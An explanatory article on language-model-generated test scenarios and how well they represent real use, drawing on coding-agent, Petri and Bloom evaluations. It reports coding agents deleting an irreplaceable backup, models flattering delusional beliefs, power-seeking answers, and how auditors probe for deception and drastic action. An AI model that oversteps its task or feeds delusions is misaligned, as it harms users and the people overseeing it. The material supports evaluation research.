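# Test scenarios generated by language models, and whether they represent real use

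## What generated test scenarios are and what they stand in for

Generated test scenarios are test cases that a language model writes for AI systems, usually by expanding a few cases that people wrote first. Companies and outside evaluators run them to learn how a model behaves, and developers can also train models on them. Each case stands in for something a real user might ask or do.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, supply a concrete starting case. A user asks a coding agent (a program that reads, edits and deletes files on the user's behalf) to tidy up a folder of five files. Two are project files, two are trash, and the fifth is an old backup that holds the only copy of the login details for a live system. A cautious agent deletes the trash and asks about the rest. Three of the four agents that Qu and colleagues tried deleted the backup as well. The researchers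 vary cases like this one in the layout of the folder, the phrasing of the request and how plainly the user marks the limits of the job. Three invented variants along those lines:

- The folder now holds forty files in nested subfolders, and the backup sits in one called "old".
- The user writes only "clean this up pls", with no word on what counts as clutter.
- The user adds that the agent may delete temporary files and must leave everything else alone.

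Generation starts from a seed, which can be a scenario that someone wrote by hand, a request from real use, or just a description of the behaviour that the evaluator wants to study. A language model, called the generating model, then writes test cases from the seed, called variants. The evaluator runs the variants on the target model, the one under test. Sometimes a short program can score the result, as in the folder example, where it only has to check which files are gone. Answers that need interpretation usually go to a judge model, another language model that reads what the target model did and scores it.

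### Why evaluators generate cases

Writing cases by hand is slow and costs more than it first seems. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, paid crowdworkers $2.50 to $3.50 for each scenario about cooperation, then read and edited every one themselves because many contained errors. They ended up with 241 usable scenarios from people and 545 of the 1,200 that a language model wrote. Later tools are much faster. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, report that they conceived, refined and generated tests for four behaviours across 16 models in only a few days.

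Published tests also become less reliable over time, because their text can end up in the training data of later models, and a good score may then reflect memorization. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) keeps its prompts private for a related reason, which is that vendors who could see them could tune their models to them. Generating tests with a model is another solution, since an evaluator can run the same seed again to get new cases.

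Generated scenarios can also stand in for situations that nobody has met yet, or that come up too rarely to study. According to Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, an evaluator with 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once only if its true rate is about 0.003% or higher. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of that size. A model with new abilities may also fail in ways that don't appear in any log of its predecessors. An evaluator who can describe such a situation can have a model write it out without waiting for it to happen.

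### Finding failures and estimating how often they happen

Evaluators use generated cases for two purposes, which have different requirements. One is finding failures. A single convincing case is enough for this, even a rare one, as long as it could really happen. If an agent deletes the only copy of someone's credentials, its developer has learned something, even if the overall mix of tests was odd.

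An evaluator looking for failures may even skew the mix on purpose. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with coding agents, using rule-based templates rather than a language model to vary the scenarios. Its sampler added a nudge or two towards overreach, tracked which kinds of scenario had made a given agent overstep, and spent more of the remaining runs on those. Over 10,000 runs, the agents overstepped 19.51% of the time, with rates from 4.80% to 57.20% depending on the pairing of agent and model. These rates are useful for locating weak spots, but they would be a poor estimate of how often an agent misbehaves in ordinary use, because the sampling favoured scenarios in which agents fail most.

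The other use is estimating prevalence: how often a behaviour occurs in real use, as a share of responses or conversations. Only this use needs a representative set. To see why, divide real use into kinds of situation that don't overlap and together cover everything. Then

$$\text{prevalence} = \sum_k w_k f_k$$

where $w_k$ is the share of real use that falls into kind $k$, and $f_k$ is the target model's failure rate on that kind. A generated set has shares of its own, $g_k$, which come from the seeds, the instructions and the habits of the generating model. Its overall failure rate is $\sum_k g_k f_k$ at best. The real shares have dropped out of the calculation.

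A hypothetical example shows how much the mix of scenarios can affect the measured failure rate. In 90% of requests to delete files, the user names the exact files, and the agent oversteps in 0.1% of those. Another 9% are vague requests about replaceable files, and the agent oversteps in 2% of them. The last 1% are vague requests when the folder contains something irreplaceable, and the agent oversteps in 20% of those. The prevalence of overstepping is therefore 0.09% + 0.18% + 0.20%, or 0.47%. A generated set with equal numbers of each kind gives 7.4% for the same agent, about sixteen times as much. A generated set can also give too low a figure. One that leaves out the third kind and keeps the other two in proportion gives 0.27%.

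Qu and colleagues measured an example of this sensitivity. They ran the same scenarios with and without text stating what the agent may touch. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, overstepped in 0.0% of the runs with the text and 17.1% of the runs without it. A set split evenly between the two versions would give a rate of about 8.6%. The figure closest to real use depends on how often users spell out permission. Qu and colleagues say that users rarely list what is off-limits, so the 17.1% figure would be closest if the scenarios resemble real work in other respects.

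Evaluators who know the real share of each kind of request can correct the mix by reweighting, but this doesn't change the failure rate $f_k$ within each kind. If the generated requests of some kind are harder than the real ones, or easier to recognise as tests, the failure rate for that kind is wrong even when the shares are right.

In practice the two uses are hard to keep separate, partly because both produce percentages. Gupta and colleagues recommend Petri, an automated tool that probes a model's behaviour broadly, for exploration and their own tool, Bloom, for measurement. Bloom measures an elicitation rate, the share of test runs on generated scenarios in which a behaviour scores at or above a set threshold (7 out of 10 in their case). They acknowledge that the true prevalence of a behaviour is generally unknown, so they validate Bloom by testing whether it separates models with a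 planted quirk from ordinary ones. It did so for nine quirks out of ten, which is good evidence that the scores track something real but doesn't show whether elicitation rates match true prevalence.

### Coverage, representativeness and validity

Coverage is the share of important kinds of situation that appear at least once in a test set. Having only a few scenarios of one kind can be nearly as bad as having none. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) shows this with a limit on how far a defect can lower the pass rate. The researchers plant defects in a working agent and count one as detected only if the pass rate drops by more than ten percentage points. A defect can only affect the scenarios that reach it. If six out of 90 scenarios use the tool that the researchers broke, the pass rate can fall by at most 6/90, or 6.7 points, so the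 suite misses the defect even if all six fail.

Representativeness is how closely the proportions and character of the cases match those of real use. A set can have full coverage and still be unrepresentative. In *SNARE*, Qu and colleagues list 24 classes of overreach and give each class between 15 and 30 of the 500 runs for every pairing of agent and model. Each class therefore makes up 3% to 6% of the runs, even though the researchers classify six as common, eight as less common and ten as rare. This is a sensible choice for a search because it guarantees that the rare classes are tested.

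A test case is valid if it tests what the evaluator thinks it tests. Chan and colleagues wanted scenarios with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, which has three conditions: both parties must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, each must do better by defecting whatever the other does, and one party's gain from defecting must leave the other worse off. A story about two rival firms can sound right but fail the second condition. A model that cooperates in that story is following its own interest, so the test doesn't show whether it would cooperate against its interest. Chan and colleagues had crowdworkers check 400 model-written scenarios, and only 34% passed.

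### Samples of real use

To judge whether generated scenarios represent real use, an evaluator needs to compare them with a real-use sample, meaning conversations or requests from people who were using an AI system for their own purposes. The main public sample is *WildChat*. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, to anyone who agreed to the publication of their chats. The released set contains 1,039,785 conversations from roughly 205,000 internet addresses, gathered between 9 April 2023 and 1 May 2024.

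WildChat's users were not a representative sample. Zhao and colleagues expect that most worked in IT, and links on Reddit brought in members of particular forums. The service required no account, which probably attracted people who wanted to keep their conversations private. At least one of two automated classifiers flagged 10.46% of user messages as toxic, and one jailbreak (a prompt meant to make a model break its rules) appears 3,903 times, from 211 users. The researchers also warn that coding questions may be overrepresented, though in their own sample of English conversations 6.7% were about coding and 61.9% were requests for writing help. Part of the writing share may come from a few kinds of request made very often. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing such logs, shows a distinct cluster of WildChat requests for prompts to use in Midjourney, an image generator.

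The conversations are also two to three years behind current use and mostly very brief, as Sheahan and Carroll point out. About 67% of their subsample had two user turns or fewer, and in 3% the user only said hello. Long tasks with tools, such as the tidy-up scenario, are largely missing. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes of apparently non-conversational traffic in it and uses only the conversations from before September 2024.

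There are other public sets, with other slants. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), LMSYS-Chat-1M holds a million conversations from a demonstration of the Vicuna model and from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models. ShareGPT is smaller and consists of chats that users chose to share. Zhao and colleagues compared the three:

| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ShareGPT |
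| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 | 94,145 |
| Turns per conversation | 2.54 | 2.02 | 3.51 |
| Average user prompt (tokens) | 296 | 70 | 94 |
| Turns in English | 53% | 78% | 92% |
| User turns flagged by OpenAI's moderation tool | 6.05% | 3.08% | 0.16% |

The flagged share differs almost fortyfold between WildChat and ShareGPT (the LMSYS figure is based on only 1,000 examples). All three datasets contain real people's requests, but an evaluator would get a very different prevalence of harmful requests depending on which one they took $w_k$ from.

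Researchers often filter these samples further before using them. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) kept only the 478,498 English transcripts in WildChat, removed immediate refusals and anything tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and drew 100,000 from the remainder. This sample suits a study of ordinary conversations that go wrong unnoticed, but it would be useless as a standard for how often people attempt jailbreaks.

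Private logs are more recent and much larger than public ones, but outsiders mostly can't see them. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* relies on Bing Copilot records that Microsoft cannot release, and repeats its analyses on WildChat so that others can check them. Even a complete log covers only one product's users. Sheahan and Carroll, who had access to OpenAI's production data, note that ChatGPT traffic contains far fewer agentic conversations than traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent. A rate measured in one product's traffic may not hold in the other's.

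### From templates to automated pipelines

Mass-produced test cases predate chatbots. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software with templates. A sentence like "I didn't love the food" became a pattern with slots for the negation, the verb and the thing, and a program filled the slots from word lists in every combination. A language model played a small part by suggesting words for the slots, which the user could sort and prune. On one set of negated sentences, a commercial sentiment classifier failed 76.4% of the time. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it. The tests were meant to find failures, and the templates were so plainly artificial that readers were unlikely to mistake 76.4% for the error rate on customers' reviews.

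Two years later Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, had language models write the questions. A prompt described a behaviour, such as seeking more power than a task requires, and asked for a question that would reveal it. *Improving model written evals for AI safety benchmarking*, a later re-examination of the part of that work on advanced AI risk, counts 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories. People wrote about a third of them, and models wrote the rest, which crowdworkers spot-checked. The re-examination found many faults that the spot-checks had not caught, including missing answer choices, wrong answer keys and unrealistic setups. It also found that Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model, gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions in the power-seeking category and 88% of the model-written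 ones. The human-written questions also had faults, so the gap alone doesn't show which figure is more accurate.

From 2025 the automation extended to the whole conversation. In Petri, as *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes it, a language model called the auditor plays the user, and often the tools as well, to build a situation around the target model over many turns. A judge model grades the transcript. The seed is now a short instruction about what to probe, and *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports that Petri's second version came with 181 of them. Because the seed gives so little detail, the auditor has to make up files, messages and tool outputs as it goes. This can lead to contrived turns of events, inconsistencies, and cues that reveal the test, according to *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with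 continuation audits* (2026). Several projects from 2026 therefore begin with a recording of a real session and have the target model continue from there.

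## How a language model turns a seed into many variants

A generation pipeline needs a seed, instructions on what to change, and usually a rule for scoring the answers. The evaluator discards broken or duplicate variants before running the rest. The methods differ mainly in what the generating model may change, and each tends to fail in a different way.

An online shop might want to test its support assistant. In the seed, a customer asks for a refund on an $80 fan heater 45 days after delivery. The shop's policy, which is in the assistant's instructions, allows refunds for 30 days, or for a year if the product is faulty. The heater works and the customer no longer wants it, so the assistant should decline. It fails the test if it promises a refund.

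### Paraphrases, personas and grids

The simplest method is to ask the model to reword the request. "Could I still return this?" and "I want my $80 back" can rest on the same facts, so the correct response stays the same. Paraphrases can show whether the assistant's answer depends on wording, but they add no new situations. Generating models also tend to stay close to the text they receive. To get realistic work requests for *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) first simply prompted a model with descriptions of job tasks, and it often did little more than reword them.

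A persona gives the generating model a person to write as, with a job, a history and a reason for asking. This makes the requests more varied, but it can also add facts that the evaluator didn't intend. For example, a "loyal customer" may mention that someone in the shop promised her a refund last week, which changes the case being tested when the evaluator wanted to change only the voice.

Evaluators can also list several attributes and have the generating model fill every combination. *AART* (2023), an early method for writing adversarial test sets with a language model's help, already aimed at coverage across several dimensions. A grid for the heater could look like this:

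| Attribute | Settings | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persona | student; retired teacher; office manager; parent of a newborn | 4 |
| Stakes | has changed their mind; needs the money for a bill; something serious depends on it | 3 |
| Phrasing | polite question; blunt demand; long story; a few words with typos; formal complaint | 5 |
| Length | one message; six messages, with the customer pressing after each refusal | 2 |

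This makes 4 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 120 variants. For each one, a program sends the generating model the seed and one combination of settings, such as a retired teacher who needs the money for a bill and tells a long story in a single message. The 60 variants with more than one customer message also need a simulated user, because the customer's later messages have to respond to what the assistant says.

A grid covers the listed attributes well but leaves out all others. No customer in these 120 variants has lost the receipt or wants an exchange, unless the generating model happens to add that detail. The grid also weights every combination equally, so each persona gets 30 variants whether parents of newborns send a quarter of the shop's refund requests or one in a thousand. Grids grow quickly too, and covering three languages and four types of product would turn the 120 variants into 1,440.

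### Variants that change the correct response

The highest level of stakes in the table is vague, so the generating model has to invent the serious consequence. For the parent, it might write this:

> I bought this heater for my baby's room. Last night the plug sparked and left a burn on the wall. I can't keep it in the house and I want my money back today.

The message follows the instruction, but the heater is now faulty. Under the shop's policy the customer has a year to claim, so the assistant should grant the refund and tell her to unplug the heater. If the scoring rule still comes from the seed, it marks the correct response as a failure and a refusal as a success.

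If ten of the 120 variants contain a fault like this, an assistant that applies the policy perfectly will decline 110 requests, grant ten, and get a failure rate of 8.3%. An assistant that refuses every request will get 0% and rank higher, although it is wrong in all ten faulty cases.

More generally, let $c$ be the share of variants whose correct response has flipped. Let $f$ be the assistant's true failure rate on the intact variants and $f'$ its true failure rate on the flipped ones. If every response is either a refund or a refusal, then

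$$\text{measured rate} = (1-c)f + c(1-f'), \qquad \text{true rate} = (1-c)f + cf'$$

and the measured rate is off by $c(1-2f')$. This error is positive for an assistant that gets most of the flipped cases right and negative for one that gets most of them wrong. It therefore favours worse assistants, and running more variants from the same pipeline won't average it out. Training on the same cases would be worse still, since the developer would be rewarding the assistant for refusing to take back a dangerous heater.

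An evaluator can reduce the problem by listing the facts that must stay fixed: the heater works, it arrived 45 days ago, and nobody at the shop has promised anything. A second model can also read each variant alongside the policy and work out the right response without seeing the seed's answer. A person then needs to check any variant where the two answers differ. The sparking heater variant is worth keeping once its answer is corrected, because an assistant should also handle exceptions to its policy correctly.

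### Mutation with a diversity gate and a verifier

Qu and colleagues built their benchmark for coding agents, the source of the folder example, with a loop that has four parts: a pool of seeds, a set of mutators, a diversity gate and a verifier. Their mutators seem to be rewriting rules rather than a language model writing freely. A pipeline with a generating model could use the same loop, though, and the loop is stricter than most about what counts as a usable variant.

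The pool contains 101 scenarios designed by experts, in 24 classes of overreach. Each class has support from at least three outside sources, such as security standards and reported incidents. A program turns every seed into a graph of possible actions, which records that an agent has to list a folder, for example, before it deletes a file there. The mutators then change five attributes, with three settings each:

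- the style of the request (terse, verbose or ambiguous)
- the folder structure (deeper, flatter or unchanged)
- the number of distracting extra actions (none, low or high)
- the traps in the scenario (all of them, only the critical ones, or a random half)
- how the agent learns what is off-limits (not at all, from a hint, or from an explicit statement)

A trap here is a rule that fires when the agent does something out of scope, such as deleting a backup. Covering every combination of settings would take 243 variants of each seed, or 24,543 in all. Qu and colleagues instead drew five per seed using Latin hypercube sampling, which makes each setting come up about equally often even in a small sample. In the finished set of 500 scenarios, each setting appears in 162 to 169.

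The diversity gate rejects a candidate if its class, sequence of actions, traps and folder layout all match those of a scenario already in the set. The verifier then checks that the file is well-formed, that an agent could reach every trap, and that an agent could also finish the task without setting any off. Its last check uses three scripted agents, one cautious, one moderate and one overeager. If $T_c$, $T_m$ and $T_o$ are the sets of traps that they set off, the scenario passes only if

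$$T_c \subseteq T_m \subseteq T_o \quad \text{and} \quad T_c \subsetneq T_o$$

A bolder agent must set off every trap that a more careful one does, and the boldest must set off at least one more than the most careful. In one clean-up scenario, the cautious script deleted only temporary files and set off no traps. The moderate script deleted an old database file and set off one, and the overeager script deleted two whole folders and set off two. If all three had set off the same traps, the scenario couldn't have distinguished careful agents from careless ones.

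The loop rejected five of 505 candidates, all of them duplicates. The verifier therefore rejected none, which could mean that the mutators produce only sound scenarios or that the checks are easy to pass. At least one fault passed the checks. When people reviewed 50 of the benchmark's runs, they agreed with 19 of the 25 that the scoring rules had flagged as overeager. Qu and colleagues trace all six disagreements to one class, about files that may change between an agent's check and its action. One of the rules for this class was trivially true whenever the folder ended up empty.

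The class makes up 15 of the 500 scenarios, but in one repeat of the benchmark it accounted for 11 of Claude Code's 62 flagged runs. If none of those 11 was a real failure, Claude Code's rate would fall from 12.4% to 10.2%. Scripted agents can show that caution affects whether a trap is set off, but someone still has to judge whether setting it off was wrong.

The benchmark also shows the difference between changing one attribute and changing five. Claude Code's 17.1-point rise without the text on what it may touch came from matched pairs, in which nothing else changed. In the full set, where everything varies at once, the gap between prompts with and without explicit limits was only 2.6 points for the same agent and model. Qu and colleagues picked the paired scenarios by hand and treat the 17.1-point figure as an upper bound for a sensitive group of cases. Matched pairs are better for finding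 out what a piece of wording does, but the size of the effect may not carry over to a broader set.

### Generating scenarios from tool specifications

Sometimes an evaluator has no scenario to start from, only the tools that an agent will use. *Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) generates complete tests from a list of tools in the format of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to language models. The list gives each tool's name, description and parameters. The pipeline never runs the tools.

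The generating model first writes a fuller description of each tool, covering its purpose, the inputs it needs and its main use. It then writes scenarios, each with a user's request, the sequence of tool calls a good agent should make, and the value of every parameter in those calls. Next it invents an output for each call, and finally it tries to split the scenario into a conversation whose later requests refer to those outputs. Given one tool for finding orders and another for issuing refunds, the model could write a request about order 4417, the two calls that should follow, and an order record for the agent to read.

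Karumuri and colleagues produced 337 scenarios this way from seven tool lists. Only 54 became multi-turn conversations, because most simple scenarios had too little content to split. Only 2.8% of the simple scenarios expanded, compared with 30.8% of the complex ones.

The main weakness is that the generating model writes both the question and the answer key. A judge model found the choice of tools fully correct in 77% of the records, but the values passed to them fully correct in only 42%. In scenarios for Redis, a data store, the user often wanted to keep something for a limited time, but the expected call left out the expiry time. An agent that correctly included it would not match the answer key.

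Other faults have the same cause. Three of the 893 expected calls used real Git commands that weren't on the list, so no agent under test could make them. The generating model also invents the output of each call separately, so an order number in one output may not match the number in the next. An agent that stops to ask about the mismatch is behaving sensibly, but it departs from the expected sequence.

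A second judge model, from a different company, gave nearly the same average score for tool use, and wrong values were again the most common fault. Karumuri and colleagues haven't yet compared these scores with human judgments. They call the model-written answers their most significant limitation and recommend using the tests to spot broad gaps and relative differences between agents.

The scenarios used every tool on six of the seven lists, but only 36 of the 64 tools on the longest list, for the drawing program Illustrator. On most lists, they also spread their calls fairly evenly over the tools they used. This helps find failures but is unlikely to match real work, in which people probably use a few tools constantly and others hardly at all. A tool list doesn't show which tools people use most.

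### Generating work requests from occupations

Wan and colleagues instead start from O\*NET, a Department of Labor database that divides the US economy into 1,016 occupations, 2,087 detailed work activities and 18,796 tasks. They first searched about 4.5 million public chatbot conversations for requests that matched these activities. They found at least 50 usable requests for 143 activities, or 6.9% of the total, and estimate that a far more expensive search of the same data would reach 38.6% at most. They therefore used a language model to generate the remaining requests.

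A staged interview replaced the plain prompts, which had produced reworded task descriptions. A language model first invents a worker, with an employer, a job title and years of experience. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, plays this worker, and an interviewer asks for a prompt that cut the time spent on a given task by 90–100%. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, checks whether someone in that job would plausibly do what the prompt describes and whether the prompt contains enough information to answer. If either check fails, the interviewer asks for a prompt that saved less time, and keeps lowering the target until a prompt passes both checks.

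This avoids bare paraphrase, but the search order means that the pipeline keeps the most ambitious request that passes the checks. The set therefore probably leans towards long, self-contained jobs, and is unlikely to include a worker who types half a question and adds the details later. This is reasonable for Wan and colleagues, who want to learn what a model can do for an occupation, but the set would be a poor guide to what people in that occupation type.

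They also compared generated requests with real ones on 20 activities that had both. The rank correlation between models' scores on the two kinds of test averaged 0.67 (1 would mean that both put the models in the same order). The generated tests for these activities agreed more closely, at 0.86, with generated tests for 20 other activities. Whether a request is real or generated seems to affect the ranking more than its subject does, although the real requests may just be noisier. Either way, these correlations compare only the order of the models, and two tests can agree on that while giving very different failure rates.

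Low cost is a large part of the appeal. Wan and colleagues say that generating 50 requests for each of 43 occupations cost under $1,000. They estimate, with only low to medium confidence, that GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark with tasks written by workers, cost more than $500,000. They also say that GDPval's tasks are higher quality.

### Petri's seed instructions and auditor

In Petri, the auditor writes most of the test during its conversation with the target model, whereas the pipelines described so far mostly write it beforehand. A seed instruction for the refund example might tell the auditor to play a customer who wants a refund the policy doesn't allow and who becomes more insistent after every refusal. The auditor then makes up the shop, the customer and the order.

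According to Anthropic, the auditor can play the user and the tools, set the target model's instructions, roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try a different approach, or write the first words of the target's next reply (prefilling). The judge model scores the transcript on several scales, such as deception of the user or cooperation with misuse. Rollback helps the auditor find failures, but the failure in a transcript may have come on the third or fourth attempt.

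Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) applied 111 seed instructions to 14 models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more and explains how its researchers write them. They brainstorm widely, including about situations that only future models might face, and draft instructions for the promising ideas. Then they try the drafts on a few models and drop any drafts that seem redundant or uninformative. Older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet are useful at this stage because they misbehave more readily. The researchers read the transcripts and revise the seed wherever the auditor did something odd, often by adding background so that the auditor has less to invent.

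The second version also has a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves before it reaches the target and sends implausible ones back for a rewrite. Together with edits to the older seeds, this unintentionally tended to place opportunities to misbehave later in the conversation, surrounded by ordinary material, and some target models missed them. Scores for taking drastic action unprompted fell for several models. Part of that fall probably reflects a weaker test, since missing an opportunity doesn't show that a model would have declined it.

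Anthropic says Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version as a collaboration with the red team of the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic advises readers to compare scores between models rather than take the absolute values at face value, because those values depend on how many seeds could bring out a given behaviour, a number it calls "largely arbitrary".

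### Bloom's four stages and its validation

Bloom, the tool by Gupta and colleagues, focuses on one behaviour at a time and writes the scenarios itself. Its seed is a configuration file containing a description of the behaviour, any example transcripts, and settings such as the number of turns and the models to use. One of their seeds is for delusional sycophancy, which they define as an AI validating and worsening a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs. This seed includes two real examples and sets the conversation length to five turns.

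The pipeline has four stages:

1. Understanding. A model reads the description and examples and writes an account of how the behaviour arises and why it matters. The later stages reuse this account.
2. Ideation. A model writes the scenarios, each with a situation, a user, instructions for the target model and an example of how the behaviour might appear. A diversity setting controls how many are new ideas and how many are small changes to an existing one.
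3. Rollout. An agent runs each scenario, playing the user and inventing the results of any tools. It stops at the maximum number of turns, or earlier if the behaviour has appeared.
4. Judgment. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and can also score qualities such as realism. Another model then writes a report on the whole suite.

In the delusional sycophancy tests, a user might claim to communicate telepathically with a pet. The agent keeps the conversation going while the target model either encourages the belief or brings the user back to reality.

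Since the agent is trying to bring the behaviour out, the elicitation rate depends on how many turns it gets. If a model had an independent 5% chance of showing the behaviour at each turn, about 23% of five-turn conversations would contain it. Actual models are less regular. In tests of whether a model favours its own work when judging it, longer conversations tended to lower the rate, because the model could take back its first answer.

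Every run of Bloom also produces new scenarios, so Gupta and colleagues say that anyone reporting a result should include the full seed configuration. The documentation for Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a version rebuilt on Petri's framework, gives the same advice. Bloom can repeat exact prompts in single-turn tests, but it can't guarantee that two generated cases differ by only one word, so the matched pairs in the coding-agent benchmark would need a different tool.

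To validate Bloom, Gupta and colleagues instructed a Claude model to show each of ten quirks. They then ran 50 conversations with the instructed model and 50 with the ordinary one, repeated this three times, and hid the instructions from both the agent and the judge. Bloom distinguished the two models on nine of the ten quirks. For example, Anthropic's shorter account of the tool reports that the instructed model defended inanimate objects as if they had moral worth in about 70% of conversations, while the ordinary model almost never did. The exception was self-promotion. Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one.

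Bloom can therefore detect a planted difference, but the conditions were favourable, because Bloom's seed and the quirky model's instructions contained the same description of the quirk. A tendency learned in training may appear only in situations that nobody thought to describe, and the experiment doesn't test whether Bloom would find it. The 70% also doesn't estimate how often the quirk would appear in real use, since ordinary users may almost never start a conversation like these.

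Gupta and colleagues checked the judge model separately. They scored 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with them most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75, and the weakest judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, reached only 0.23. With only 40 transcripts, the true correlation for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.9. The two leading judges also had an advantage, because Gupta and colleagues had refined the judge's prompts by studying those models' mistakes.

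A high rank correlation doesn't guarantee an accurate elicitation rate. A judge that scored every transcript two points too high would still rank them correctly, but more of them would reach the threshold of 7. Gupta and colleagues therefore also sorted the scores into low, medium and high. Opus 4.1 agreed with the human scores most consistently in the low and high groups, and the researchers found no systematic error in the few cases where one score was low and the other high.

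## How different the variants are from one another

If the shop in the refund example simply asked a generating model 120 times for a customer who wants to return a working heater, it would get 120 messages but probably far fewer situations. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) prints three stories that a model wrote from the opening words "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman called Elara vanishes and her side of the bed is cold. Running near-copies like these costs as much as running new cases, and the evaluator learns much less from them.

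### Why repeated sampling gives similar cases

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random according to its probability. Every call with the same prompt starts from the same probabilities, and the model has no record of its earlier calls. If a prompt asks for a customer returning a heater, and one reason for the return has a probability of 50%, about half the generated customers will give that reason.

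Preference training, in which developers train a model towards the answers that human raters prefer, narrows the output further. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. The raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model (one without this later training) gave it a higher probability. In other words, they liked typical text. Zhang and colleagues then derived the effect on the trained model. Among answers of equal quality, a base probability $p_i$ becomes

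$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{\gamma}}{\sum_j p_j^{\gamma}}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the raters' taste for typical text and $\beta$ is how firmly training holds the model to its starting point. Any taste for typical text makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, so common answers gain and rare ones shrink. Suppose a base model gives four reasons for a return with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. If $\gamma$ is 2, these become about 68%, 25%, 6% and 0.7%. Among 120 variants, the expected number with the rarest reason drops from six to less than one.

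Preference data can't be the only cause, though. Zhang and colleagues also measured the variety of poems from successive versions of one model, on a scale where 100% is the most varied. The base model scored 45.4%. Training on example answers lowered the score to 20.8%, and preference training then lowered it to 10.8%, so most of the loss came before preference training began.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a similar pattern with a different test. They asked models to answer at random according to a given distribution, then measured how far the answers were from it on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. For OLMo-2, a model whose developers released every training stage, the gap grew at each stage, from 0.236 to 0.442. It also grew in a Mistral model whose public description mentions no preference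 training. More training on ordinary text and code did not widen the gap. The cause therefore seems to be training to follow instructions in general, which nearly every model used to generate test scenarios has had.

When researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it picked 42 in 78% of calls. When they ruled out 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls. Personas added less variety than one might hope. When the researchers put the same survey question to the same persona 50 times, 57% of the combinations of persona and question gave the same answer every time. Asking the same persona again therefore adds very little, though a new persona may change the answer.

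Evaluators can raise the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities of possible next tokens, to make the variants differ more. But Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied 14 models and found that unusual but sensible tokens are mixed in with nonsensical ones among the low-probability tokens. A higher temperature makes both more likely, and the errors accumulate over a long text. Raising the temperature may also not add enough variety. Jang and colleagues calculate that getting a 70/30 split in one of their harder tests would take a temperature near 17, but the maximum setting is 2.

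*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's output can be more varied than the data it should match, depending on the model and the dataset, so an evaluator has to measure the variety of each set of scenarios.

### Sameness within and across models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 100 open-ended requests from real chats and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Two texts with much the same meaning have a similarity close to 1, while answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average was 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto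 for a social media page.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, got almost the same within-model figure from 15 newer models, but they dispute its meaning because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. In the original data, pairs of answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues measured exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. Neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

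Counting ideas directly avoids part of this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues used a model to label what each of 750 metaphors compared time to, and 80.5% mentioned a river. They summarise such counts with an effective number, $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the share of answers with idea $i$. Three ideas give 3 if they are equally common and less otherwise. The 617 answers that settled on a single metaphor came from 15 models, but their effective number was 1.86. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics, so this is close to a worst case, but it suggests that using more models to generate scenarios can add less variety than an evaluator might expect.

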